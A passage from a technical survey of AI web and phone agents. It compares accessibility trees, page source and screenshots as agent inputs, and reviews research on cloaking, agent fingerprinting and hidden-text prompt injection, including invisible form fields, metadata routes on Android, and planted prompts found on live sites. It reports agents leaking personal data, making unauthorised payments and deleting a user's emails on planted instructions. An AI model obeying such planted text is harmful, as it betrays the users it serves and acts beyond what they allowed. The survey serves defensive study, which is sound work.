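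An agent with memory can also draw on what it observed earlier. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier conversations when the user moved to a new tab. Near the end of the study, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, collected from pages it had read at different times. A false claim on one site could resurface in the same way during a task on another, without any planted instruction and long after the user closed the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank page whose telephone number the agent later repeats as the real one.

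People want these products partly because they can read across sites. Lee, Keum and colleagues observe in *Site Isolation is Dead* that an agent has to read one site and write on another to email a summary of an article. Roesner and Kohlbrenner accordingly describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as having weaker agent features and stronger security. Later proposals try to restrict which sites an agent may combine.

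### A different page for agents

A web server that can recognise an agent can send it one version of a page and send people another, a practice called cloaking. In the notation above, the attacker now controls a function c(v), where v is what the server can detect about the visitor. The agent observes f(e, c(agent)), and a person who opens the same address receives c(human).

Cloaking removes the advantage that screenshots had in the six-note example. A cloaked page can display its false claim in large black type, and the screenshot agent receives an accurate picture of a page the user never gets. The gap between what the agent and the user see is smaller when the agent works in a browser window the user is watching, because both look at the same copy. It is widest when the agent fetches pages on a remote machine and returns only an answer.

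Agents are often easy to recognise, and some identify themselves. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests cryptographically, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The signature helps honest sites admit agents they welcome, but a dishonest site could use it just as easily to pick out agents to deceive.

Servers can also identify agents that do not announce themselves, by combining small technical traits into a fingerprint. Kang and colleagues sent six web agents through a set of test pages 30 times each and compared them with 30 human volunteers and three conventional web crawlers. They recorded the timing of requests, details of the encrypted connection, the headers a browser sends with each request, and the visitor's mouse and keyboard activity. Timing alone identified 85.7% of visits correctly. Mouse and keyboard activity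 alone separated all the agents from each other and from people.

Part of that fingerprint comes from how the agent perceives and acts on the page. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worked from screenshots, so they moved a pointer and pressed keys. Skyvern and AutoGen, which act on page elements directly, filled in text boxes with almost no keystrokes. The perfect score comes from complete visits to one purpose-built site. After only three requests, the combined method scored a little over 60% on F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications. Kang and colleagues did not test the method on later versions of the agents and expect its accuracy to decline as agents change.

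A second study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result. Between January and May 2026, the researchers ran six web agents on test sites with various bot defences. Some agents got past every defence, but all six differed recognisably from people and from one another. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. This counts against the remedy Zychlinski (2025) proposes in *A Whole New World*, that agents vary their browser settings to blend in with human visitors.

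Zychlinski also tested an attack in which a small internal website showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed agents a version that demanded a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The test used one page and models from 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives no useful estimate of how often it would work on current agents.

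Cloaking can deceive an agent without a planted instruction. The security firm SPLX invented a job advertisement and five candidates, each with a résumé on a separate web page. One candidate's page served AI agents a version with grander titles and more leadership experience. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the firm supplied the résumés that people would see, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. The agent did nothing wrong with the information it had. Training it to refuse instructions in web pages would not have prevented the deception, because the page contained none.

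Publishers have begun openly serving separate pages to agents as a business. TIME magazine's programme of advertising to agents began on July 28, 2026, and admitted roughly 70 agents, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The magazine hopes the advertisements will bring in revenue (Tangermann, 2026, *Time Magazine Now Running Ads Meant Specifically to Influence AI Agents*).

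For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) requested the same TIME article repeatedly from one computer, changing only the line that identifies the browser or bot. Requests labeled as Chrome received a normal page of 303,235 bytes, while those labeled as Anthropic's crawler received 13,409 bytes of plain formatted text. Requests labeled as Google's search crawler received the human version, and those labeled as two of OpenAI's bots received nothing.

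The short version helps agents because long inputs can hurt a model's performance. But the short version of a list of inventions also contained questions and answers about Ally Bank, written in the bank's marketing language, that were not on the page for people. Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, called the advertisements deceptive. They are labeled "sponsored" in the text that agents receive, but the user learns this only if the agent passes it on.

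## Page source and accessibility trees: effect on task success

The accessibility tree is far shorter than the page source, so for several years most builders of web agents used it or shortened the source in other ways. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these shorter inputs help weaker models but limit stronger ones.

### How a browser builds the tree

The browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM and the page's styles. It drops elements that the styles hide completely or that the page's author marked with `aria-hidden`, and usually skips containers that only serve the layout. It then works out a role, a name and a state for each remaining element.

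The role normally comes from the tag, so `<button>` becomes a button, unless the page's author overrides it with a `role` attribute. The browser chooses the name by checking several sources in a fixed order and using the first that isn't empty. For a text box, it checks for an element the author has designated as the label, then an `aria-label` attribute, then an ordinary `<label>`, and finally a tooltip or placeholder text. Buttons and links can take their names from the text inside them, and images from their alternative text.

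The state includes whether a box is ticked, a control is disabled or a menu is open. The tree's record of this state can be more current than the source's. If somebody ticks a box, the browser updates the tree, but the `checked` attribute in the HTML doesn't change unless the page or the harness updates it.

Take three controls from an imaginary email page:

```html
<button aria-label="Archive"><svg class="icon-box"></svg></button>
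<button><svg class="icon-trash"></svg></button>
<div class="btn" onclick="send()">Send</div>
```

The tree would look roughly like this:

```
[12] button "Archive"
[13] button
     text "Send"
```

All three look and work like buttons on the screen. In the accessibility tree, the first has both a role and a name. The second has no name, because the page's author used a bin icon without a label. The third has no button role, because the browser treats a `<div>` as a container even when it has a click handler. An agent reading the source could guess the missing name and role from `icon-trash` and `onclick`, neither of which is in the tree.

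### What the tree leaves out

The tree's hierarchy follows the code, which may differ from the layout on the screen, so two fields that appear side by side can be far apart in the tree. Some harnesses, especially for desktop software, add each element's position and size, but these don't show which of two overlapping elements is in front.

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) describes an airline website where a privacy notice covered the flight search form, but the accessibility tree listed the notice and the form at the same level. The agent tried to change the departure airport, which it could not reach until it had dealt with the notice. The trees in the study also listed items hidden behind other windows, and sometimes listed one visible link twice under different roles.

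Pages can also draw charts, maps or whole documents on a canvas, an area that a script fills with pixels. The accessibility tree then contains at most one empty element for the canvas, unless the page's author has supplied a text version. The page source doesn't contain the drawing either, though it may contain the data behind it.

Elements often lack names. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured missing names in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Much as in a browser, an Android screen reader announces an element by the text it shows or by a description the developer wrote. The study counted an element as needing a description if it showed no text and was either an image or something a user could tap or fill in.

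Rico, a collection from 2017, had descriptions for 17.7% of these elements, and AndroidControl, from 2024, had them for 57.3%. Text fields, checkboxes and other inputs had them least often in both, at 2.2% and 27.2%. Counting the hint text inside a field as a name raises the AndroidControl figure for inputs only to 31.0%. A wrong guess is likely to matter most for inputs, since the agent may type a value into the wrong field.

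These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because some of the unlabelled images are decorative and need no description. They also don't show that developers have improved by 40 points, because the newer collection covers fewer apps, chosen for a different purpose. The study measured descriptions and did not test agents, so it doesn't show how many tasks fail because an element has no name. Benchmarks based on the recorded demonstrations may understate such failures, because the icons people used in them were better labelled than others on the same screens. About 70% of the tappable icons that people used had descriptions, compared with about 61% of the others.

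### A result about keyboards

An agent seems to complete fewer tasks when it has to rely on accessibility tools. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, a CHI conference paper, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer. It completed 78.3% of them under normal conditions and 41.7% in a condition meant to resemble the use of a screen reader.

That condition restricted the agent's actions but not its observations. The agent could use only the keyboard, but it still received screenshots of the whole screen. A screen reader was running, but the agent could use neither its speech nor the accessibility tree, so the result doesn't show how well an agent works from the tree. The instructions also differed. The agent had 100 steps instead of 50, so a tighter step limit can't explain the drop.

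Eight blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% of the same tasks, also without a mouse. Their screen reader announced which control was active, while the agent didn't have this output and often sent commands to the wrong window. Giving the agent the screen reader's output might close part of the gap, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues propose testing this.

Another condition did restrict observation by magnifying the agent's view to 150%, which put much of the screen out of sight. The paper reports 28.3% success in this condition, but also states that the agent completed only two of the 60 tasks, or about 3%. The magnified view clearly lowered success, but these conflicting figures leave the size of the effect uncertain.

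### Page source against tree

A fair comparison of the two representations has to keep the agent's actions the same. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) did this on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing workplace requests. The test used 33 types of task with ten variants each, or 330 tasks, and allowed the agent at most 15 steps per task. The agent always acted by naming an element's identifier, whether it received the accessibility tree or the page source.

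The source in this experiment also included layout information from the style sheets. It averaged about 56,700 tokens per step, compared with 6,700 for the tree. A third condition added a screenshot to the tree, for an average of about 7,400 tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for ten of the 15 configurations.

| Model and reasoning effort | Tree | Tree and screenshot | Page source | Source minus tree |
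|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8 | 59.7 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5 | 48.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5 | 32.7 | 34.5 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7 | no image input | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7 | no image input | 38.8 | −7.9 |
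| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4 | no image input | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 44.8 | 39.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | no image input | 3.6 | −14.6 |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more capable models should receive the source and less capable ones the tree. But two models that did about equally well with the tree responded differently to the source. gpt-oss-20b scored 46.4% with the tree and fell by 19 points with the source, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.5% and rose by 11. A builder could not have predicted this from their scores with the tree. The ability that matters seems to be finding and using the right details in a long input. Earlier sections showed that a long input can hurt a model's performance even when it contains everything the model needs.

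More reasoning also increased the benefit for the models that gained from the page source. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points at low reasoning effort and 17.5 at high. But gpt-oss-20b lost 1.8 points at low effort and 18.8 at high, mostly because extra reasoning helped it much more with the accessibility tree than with the source.

The effect of the page source depended on the kind of task. With it, GPT-5.1 at high effort had a net gain of 29 successes on the 60 list-filtering tasks, 22 on the 60 sorting tasks and 10 on the 40 chart-reading tasks, but six fewer successes on the 50 form-filling tasks. More than half of gpt-oss-20b's loss came from ordering items in a catalogue, where the source made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

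### Covered buttons and invented identifiers

To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions the browser rejected, leaving out network failures and similar faults. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer of these errors with the page source than with the accessibility tree, while gpt-oss-20b made more.

When models received the page source instead of the accessibility tree, their clicks landed less often on another element covering the target. This held for every model in the analysis, and the stronger ones improved most. The likely reason is `z-index`, a style property that helps determine which element lies in front, which was in this experiment's page source but not in the tree. A strong model could have used it to work out that a menu covered a button, then closed the menu first. This would fit the airline example, but nobody tested it by removing `z-index` from the source,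 and the source differs from the tree in many other ways.

In other errors, the agent named an identifier that didn't exist on the page. With the page source, these errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. They also rose for Gemini with a small reasoning budget, but not with a large one. A long page contains many similar identifiers, and a weaker model appears to lose track of them and make one up.

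The accessibility tree came as an indented list and the page source as tagged text, so a model with more practice on tagged text might have done better with the source for that reason alone. Enomoto and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with both representations in the same format. The strong models still did better with the source and the weak ones with the tree, but the size of the difference changed. GPT-5.1's gain from the source shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3 when both were tagged, and Gemini's shrank from 11.2 to 2.7 when both were indented, so part of the source's original advantage came from its tagged format.

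Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised task success for the strong models by 1.2 to 6.7 points. For GPT-5.1 at low effort, the screenshot provided three quarters of the benefit of the full page source and used about 700 extra tokens, but at high effort it provided less than a quarter of the benefit. The study didn't test the page source and a screenshot together, so we can't tell whether they supply the same missing information.

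Earlier observations helped too. GPT-5.1's success rate at high effort rose from 55.8% with only the current tree to 58.8% when it also received the trees from the previous nine steps. It did equally well when it received only the changes between steps, which used 13,670 tokens instead of 39,011. Agents with some history were less likely to repeat the action they had just taken.

These results all come from one platform, whose pages share a coding style, and from agents that select page elements by identifier. An agent that clicks by coordinates can't make the error of inventing an identifier, and it might use layout information differently. The models tested also predate the current generation. If the pattern continues, today's strongest models should gain at least as much from the page source, but that is an extrapolation.

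### The case for shorter observations

The preference for short observations began when models could not read a whole page. WorkArena pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, more than early language models could accept. Before long inputs became routine, AgentOccam simplified the accessibility tree by merging redundant elements and compacting tables and lists. It also kept past observations only from steps in the current part of the task. These changes improved its agents' performance, which helped make shortening standard practice.

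*Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shortens the page source separately for each step. A planning model looks at a screenshot and writes a small sub-task, such as finding the destination field. A second model turns the sub-task into weighted keywords, and an ordinary program scores every interactive element on the page by how well it matches them. A match in the visible text counts for more than one in a screen-reader label, which counts for more than one in a class name. Only the top 20 elements go to the model that chooses where to click.

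Given the correct sub-task, a small model trained for the job chose the right element 46.8% of the time from the unpruned HTML and 88.3% of the time from the shortlist. This large improvement is for a single step, with the planning already done. The filter was also tested with two 2024 models on 30 live-website tasks. It raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 26.3% to 31.6%, a difference of one or two tasks. The stronger GPT-4o stayed at 42.1%, as the WorkArena results would suggest.

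### Finding what a page can't do without

Most of these methods rely on a guess about what matters. The WorkArena group tests this in a second paper, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026). They start from a successful run and look for the smallest set of details in one observation whose removal makes the task fail, which they call the minimal failure set. A detail can be an element's tag, its text or a single attribute, so the button `<button value="OK">Submit</button>` has three details that they can remove separately.

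Trying every combination would take up to 2ⁿ runs for a page with n details, so they use a shortcut in two stages:

1. While performing the task, the agent lists the details it relied on at each step. The experimenters later replay the run in a fresh browser up to that step, delete all the listed details and let the agent continue. If it fails in two independent attempts, the list becomes a candidate. The average candidate on WorkArena has 6.8 details.
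2. An algorithm from software debugging then splits the candidate into groups and tests whether deleting fewer details still causes the failure. It stops when restoring any one detail would prevent the failure. To save time on WorkArena, it checks only whether the agent repeats the wrong action from the first stage, and doesn't run the whole task again.

On WorkArena, 63 of 99 runs succeeded. The group sampled 321 steps from them, of which 81 passed the first stage and 59 gave a usable set. The low yield suggests that an agent can often do without the details it says it used, perhaps because the page repeats them. The final sets contained fewer than two details on average.

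The group then scored each shortening method by its *coverage*, the share of these sets that the method keeps whole. Coverage closely tracked how often agents succeeded with the shortened pages, even after allowing for how much text each method kept. The measure is slightly strict. If a page shows a price twice, the minimal failure set contains both copies, so a method that keeps only one gets no credit for that set, although the agent could still succeed. Comparing the methods on WorkArena by coverage took 48 minutes instead of 232 hours.

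Which details matter depends on the site. On WebLinx, a benchmark that scores single steps on many websites, dropping all text would lower coverage by 59.5 points, far more than dropping any one tag or attribute. On WorkArena, text accounted for 30.5 points, the `value` attribute for 22.0, `id` for 16.9 and `class` for 10.2. The accessibility tree normally keeps text and values but does not include `id` and `class`, which may be another reason agents did better with the page source on WorkArena.

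Shortening the page source also takes time. On WorkArena, an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-122B needed 65.7 seconds per step with the full source. Asking a large language model to select the relevant elements took longer, at 105.7 seconds per page. *Prune4Web*'s method took 28.3 seconds, though with a much larger model than the small ones trained for it.

The best compromise was a simple pruning program that a language model had repeatedly revised to improve its coverage. It ran in a tenth of a second and cut the total time to 30.2 seconds per step, but the agent's success rate fell to 84% of its original level. On WebLinx, the corresponding program made the agent 3.1 times faster, and the success rate fell to 89% of its original level. Such a program may also need retuning when the site changes. Ishmam and Marino recreated three websites in six historical designs each and found that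 text-based agents trained on a single design became brittle on the others.

### Restoring structure while cutting text

A shorter observation can also restore information that the tree lost. A11y-Compressor, the system behind the airline example, first separates pop-ups from the background, detecting them by words such as "cookie" and by comparing the current tree with the previous one. It then removes duplicates and irrelevant elements, shortens long paragraphs and sorts the rest into regions of the screen. With this version of the tree, the agent on the airline's site dealt with the privacy notice before turning to the form.

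Takeshita and colleagues tested the method with one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark of computer use. The method cut the average observation from 8,758 tokens to 1,910 and raised success from 15.6% to 20.7%, counting a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Cutting redundant text alone left success at 15.6%, while separating pop-ups alone or sorting into regions alone lowered it to 13.4%. A competing method that used a small language model to pick out relevant lines also cut the text by about two thirds, and scored 15.1%. Shortening the text saved tokens, but this agent's success rate improved only when the system also restored some of the screen's structure.

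*Region4Web* (2026) takes the regrouping further. It divides a web page's accessibility tree into functional regions and has a language model check for badly formed ones. For each region, a model then writes a short phrase for its purpose and one or two sentences about its current content and the actions available. This gives the agent an overview that neither the source nor the tree contains, but the agent depends on another model's judgement of what to mention. If the summary of a checkout region leaves out a ticked insurance box, the aliasing from the earlier checkout example returns. Coverage would not reveal the omission, because it applies only to methods that select parts of the original page, and Region4Web rewrites the page.

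## Hidden text: deception through page source and accessibility trees

A browser turns a page's code into the picture a user sees. An agent that observes the page source or the accessibility tree gets its text before the browser draws the page, so it can read words that never appear on the screen. Text inputs therefore create the agent-only part of the visibility gap, where the agent observes something the user has no chance to notice.

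The simplest way to do this is to hide text with styling. On the bin-collection page, only agents that read the source or the extracted text received the undisplayed note. Text that is transparent or positioned outside the window normally enters the accessibility tree as well, and web developers deliberately place text outside the window for people who use screen readers.

Descriptive metadata needs no styling to hide it, because browsers don't normally display it. It includes the labels and image descriptions that the accessibility tree uses as names. It also includes the structured data that many sites publish for search engines, which appears only in the page source.

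Attackers use invisible form fields for a different purpose, to collect data. The user has already asked the agent to type an address or a card number, so the attacker only has to get the agent to type it in the wrong field.

### A form field nobody can see

In *EIA*, an early study of such fields, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested the Environmental Injection Attack on 177 steps in which an agent had to enter a personal detail, taken from recorded tasks on real websites. They added a fully transparent field to a copy of each page, with text that presented it as the correct one. In their scenario, the site's developers are malicious or have unknowingly used a contaminated code library. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the planted field and typed the correct personal detail into it.

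The agent, SeeAct, ran on three models of the time. With GPT-4V, the most effective version of the attack succeeded in 70% of steps, and the agent performed 78% of steps correctly when there was no attack. The figures were 49% and 55% for a large open model, and 16% and 10% for a small one. The stronger agents leaked more, probably in part because the attack only works if the agent can fill in forms. The 70% is a best case for the attacker, since the same version succeeded in only 4% of steps when the field was in the worst position on the page.

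After a leak, the agent nearly always continued its task as usual. Warning the model about planted text barely changed the results, and VirusTotal, a standard tool for detecting malicious pages, flagged none of the pages.

Liao and colleagues also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might include travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. This never worked with transparent text, because SeeAct first describes its next action, including what to type, from a screenshot alone. It then uses the page source to find the right element, so it had already decided what to type when it read the hidden text. When the experimenters made the text faintly visible, at 20% opacity, it reached the screenshot stage too. GPT-4V then gave away the full request in up to 16% of steps, while the two open models still never did.

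These models are long out of date, and the test covered only single steps on stored pages. But the zero shows that a hybrid agent's exposure depends on both whether the hidden text reaches it and which of its parts receives the text.

### Nine routes into a phone agent

Android also builds an accessibility tree, and many phone agents use it as their main input. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi et al., 2026) tested nine ways of getting planted text into such agents. The tests ran on real Samsung phones and used two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B.

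The user's request was always harmless, such as summarising the day's calendar. On eight routes, the planted text was meant to make the agent open the phone's settings, look up the build number (which identifies the phone's software version) and report it. The ninth route was a poisoned guidance document that MobileRun's planning component consults. The document never appears on the screen, so it belongs with the tool-side channels in a later section.

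They ran every combination of route, model and configuration five times. MobileRun had four configurations, with and without screenshots and with and without a separate planning stage, which gives 20 trials per route for each model. The guidance document worked only with the planning stage, so it had ten trials per model. Mobile-Use had one configuration, which always included screenshots, so each model had five trials per route. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

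| Location of the planted text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| Pop-up in the app in use | 75 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Pop-up from another app | 50 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden accessibility metadata | 95 | 65 | 80 | 40 |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Description of a calendar event | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
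| Grocery list in a notes app | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Notes field of a contact | 85 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Guidance document | 100 | 100 | not applicable | not applicable |

To test the hidden-metadata route, the researchers built an app that showed the user ordinary text and exposed the instruction only in the accessibility tree. In MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. In Mobile-Use, it succeeded in 80% with Gemma and 40% with Qwen. The 40% comes from two successes in five trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, since a true rate of 45% would produce no successes in five trials about one time in 20.

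Averaged over the routes, the success rate in MobileRun was 82.2% for Gemma and 54.4% for Qwen, compared with 75.0% and 15.0% in Mobile-Use. The MobileRun averages include the guidance document, which has no equivalent in Mobile-Use. Without it, they fall to 80% and 49%. The framework therefore made little difference for Gemma but a large difference for Qwen.

Adding screenshots to MobileRun raised Gemma's average success rate from 85% to 90% without the planning stage, but lowered it from 89% to 62% with planning. Qwen's average fell from 55% to 43% without planning and from 58% to 51% with it.

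Screenshots helped mainly against notifications and pop-ups in the app in use. With the guidance document left out and both models combined, attacks succeeded in 112 of 160 trials without screenshots and 94 of 160 with them. Notifications and pop-ups account for 14 of the 18 fewer successes, perhaps because a screenshot makes it obvious that a message is an interruption. Attacks through hidden metadata succeeded in 16 of 20 trials both with and without screenshots, even though this was the route where a screenshot could have revealed that the text wasn't on the screen. These agents evidently did not compare the two inputs when they received both.

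### From reading to harm

Deivasigamani and colleagues recorded three outcomes for each trial. In *context drift*, the agent takes the planted instruction into its reasoning or plan, which corresponds to adoption in the earlier formula. Merely quoting the instruction or reporting it to the user doesn't count. An *unauthorised action* is at least one step towards the attacker's goal, such as opening the settings. *Attack success* means that the agent completes the goal. Converted from the published rates into numbers of trials, the results are:

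| Framework and model | Trials | Adopted | Acted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 170 | 156 | 150 | 138 |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 170 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 40 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 40 | 13 | 11 | 6 |

In MobileRun, Qwen was safer than Gemma almost entirely because it adopted fewer instructions. It completed the attack in 88 of the 94 cases where it adopted one. In Mobile-Use, it completed the attack in fewer than half of such cases. Mobile-Use divides the work among several components, and one of them may have stopped some attacks partway, but the study doesn't isolate which.

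The success rate alone does not capture some of these failures. With hidden metadata in Mobile-Use, Qwen adopted the instruction in four of five trials, took an unauthorised action in all four and completed the attacker's task in two. P(adopt | reach) was therefore 0.8 and P(complete | adopt) was 0.5, giving an overall success rate of 0.4. In the other two trials where it adopted the instruction, the agent went to look for the build number but did not report it. If the attacker's goal had needed only one step, such as sending a message, those two trials might also have ended in harm.

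The adoption figures are the least certain because they depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Settings pages left open by earlier trials may also have made some later attacks easier.

### Tests of a commercial browser agent

Companies that sell browser agents run similar tests. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced a browser extension that lets the Claude model act on web pages. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safety measures and 11.2% with them.

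A separate set covered four types of attack specific to browsers, including hidden form fields in the page's structure, text in web addresses, and text in tab titles. The success rate of these attacks fell from 35.7% to 0%, though the post doesn't give the number of trials behind either figure.

Addresses and tab titles are on the screen, but few people read them closely. They are also easy to forget when classifying agents by their inputs. The screenshot agent in Weblica, for example, receives the page's address as text, so an attacker can use the address to show it words that are not in the page.

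Later figures are lower, but they come from different tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it tested the extension with an adaptive automated attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. With this model, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These are shares of attempts, so the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded may be considerably higher.

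Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists browser use among the areas where resistance to prompt injection improved most. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the card reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. These results don't separate hidden page elements from visible text, so they can't be compared directly with the 35.7%.

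### Planted text on real websites

Researchers have found many instructions to AI systems on public websites, but almost no proof that any of them caused harm. In one of the first large-scale searches, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases and checked the matches by hand. They found planted prompts on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 prompts on 11,722 pages. The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording and pages that show their prompts only to agents.

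Website operators had planted 78% of the prompts. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data.

More than half of the prompts were in HTTP response headers, which a server sends with a page. Headers are not part of the page source, the accessibility tree or the screenshot, so these prompts reach a model only if its software passes on the server's raw response.

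Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the prompts. The models followed the planted prompt in 3.9% of trials when given extracted text, 1.1% when given the HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% when given the raw response. Some of these rates are low partly because inputs were too long for the model, which was the main reason a fifth of the HTML trials produced no usable answer. Excluding those trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so most of the gap between HTML and extracted text remains.

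Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to the markup, which can show a model that a sentence was hidden. An extractor removes the markup, so the sentence looks like ordinary text. Some of the gap between text and snapshots may arise simply because a snapshot can leave out the hidden sentence. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of web archives, which found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at promotion. There were few attempts to steal data, and the prompts showed little sophistication. The number of malicious prompts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

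Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more alarming examples in March 2026. Its twelve cases include attempts to make agents delete a database, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Another page, a fraudulent advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 attempts to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The cases show what the attackers wanted, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an ad-reviewing system in actual use.

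In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* tested two live campaigns on 26 models in a closed environment. One campaign used fake software documentation, with hidden text and search-engine data that directed agents to pay $3 for a licence. Four models paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, so the result shows what the page could do to a poorly protected agent.

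The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the models accepted the fake site when they also received the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Having the real site for comparison therefore protected the models, even though they still received the hidden text.

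OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions financial losses in its summary, but an AI system wrote that summary. Zscaler's own report identifies no agent that paid outside its tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and the page also showed its payment options to human visitors.

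The cases aren't all independent either. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to a single GitHub account.

### Would filtering hidden text solve the problem?

An obvious remedy for text that people can't see is to delete it before the agent reads the page. This would remove most of the prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found, 87% of which they classified as not visible to users.

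But a filter needs a definition of "visible". Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below the usual accessibility standard or it was outside the visible part of the window. A user may still be able to read such text or scroll to it. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its detections as visible plain text, including lines in page footers. The two collections also come from different sources, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. A strict filter would delete many legitimate footers and pale captions, while a lenient one would let faint text through, as in the 20% opacity experiment.

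A filter would also delete text the agent needs. On the email page from the previous section, it would delete the label "Archive" and leave the agent with an unlabeled button. Liao and colleagues make the same point about labels that explain what a form is for, and add that many legitimate elements start transparent and fade in later. Removing every transparent element could break the page for the agent. Deleting only suspicious wording is no easier, because the text in their attack resembled the ordinary guidance beside many form fields.

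Filtering out hidden text also wouldn't stop instructions in text that anyone can read. Deivasigamani and colleagues placed instructions in a web page, a calendar event, a note and a contact, where a user could see them. In MobileRun, these visible instructions succeeded in an average of 85% of trials with Gemma and 69% with Qwen, compared with 95% and 65% for instructions in hidden metadata. In Mobile-Use, the visible instructions averaged 80% with Gemma and 20% with Qwen, compared with 80% and 40% for the hidden ones. The wording differed between locations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding. But it gives little reason to think that hiding an instruction, which mainly keeps the user from noticing it, also makes a model much more likely to follow it.

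Attackers who expect a filter for hidden text can put their instructions in visible text instead. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents 14,719 sample pages for testing defences, with some attacks in hidden elements and others in visible passages that a language model has rewritten to suit the page's subject. In one successful attack in Anthropic's early tests, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. A filter for hidden text would not have removed that email, because reading the inbox was part of the task.

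## Screen pixels: effect on task success

An agent that observes only the screen never receives text the browser doesn't draw, so most of the hiding places in the previous section don't work against it. But it also loses the names, roles and element numbers that came with that text. To fill in a form, it has to read each label in the picture, decide which nearby rectangle belongs to it and choose a point inside that rectangle to click. It also has to work out what the picture omits, such as the rest of a long page or the options in a closed menu.

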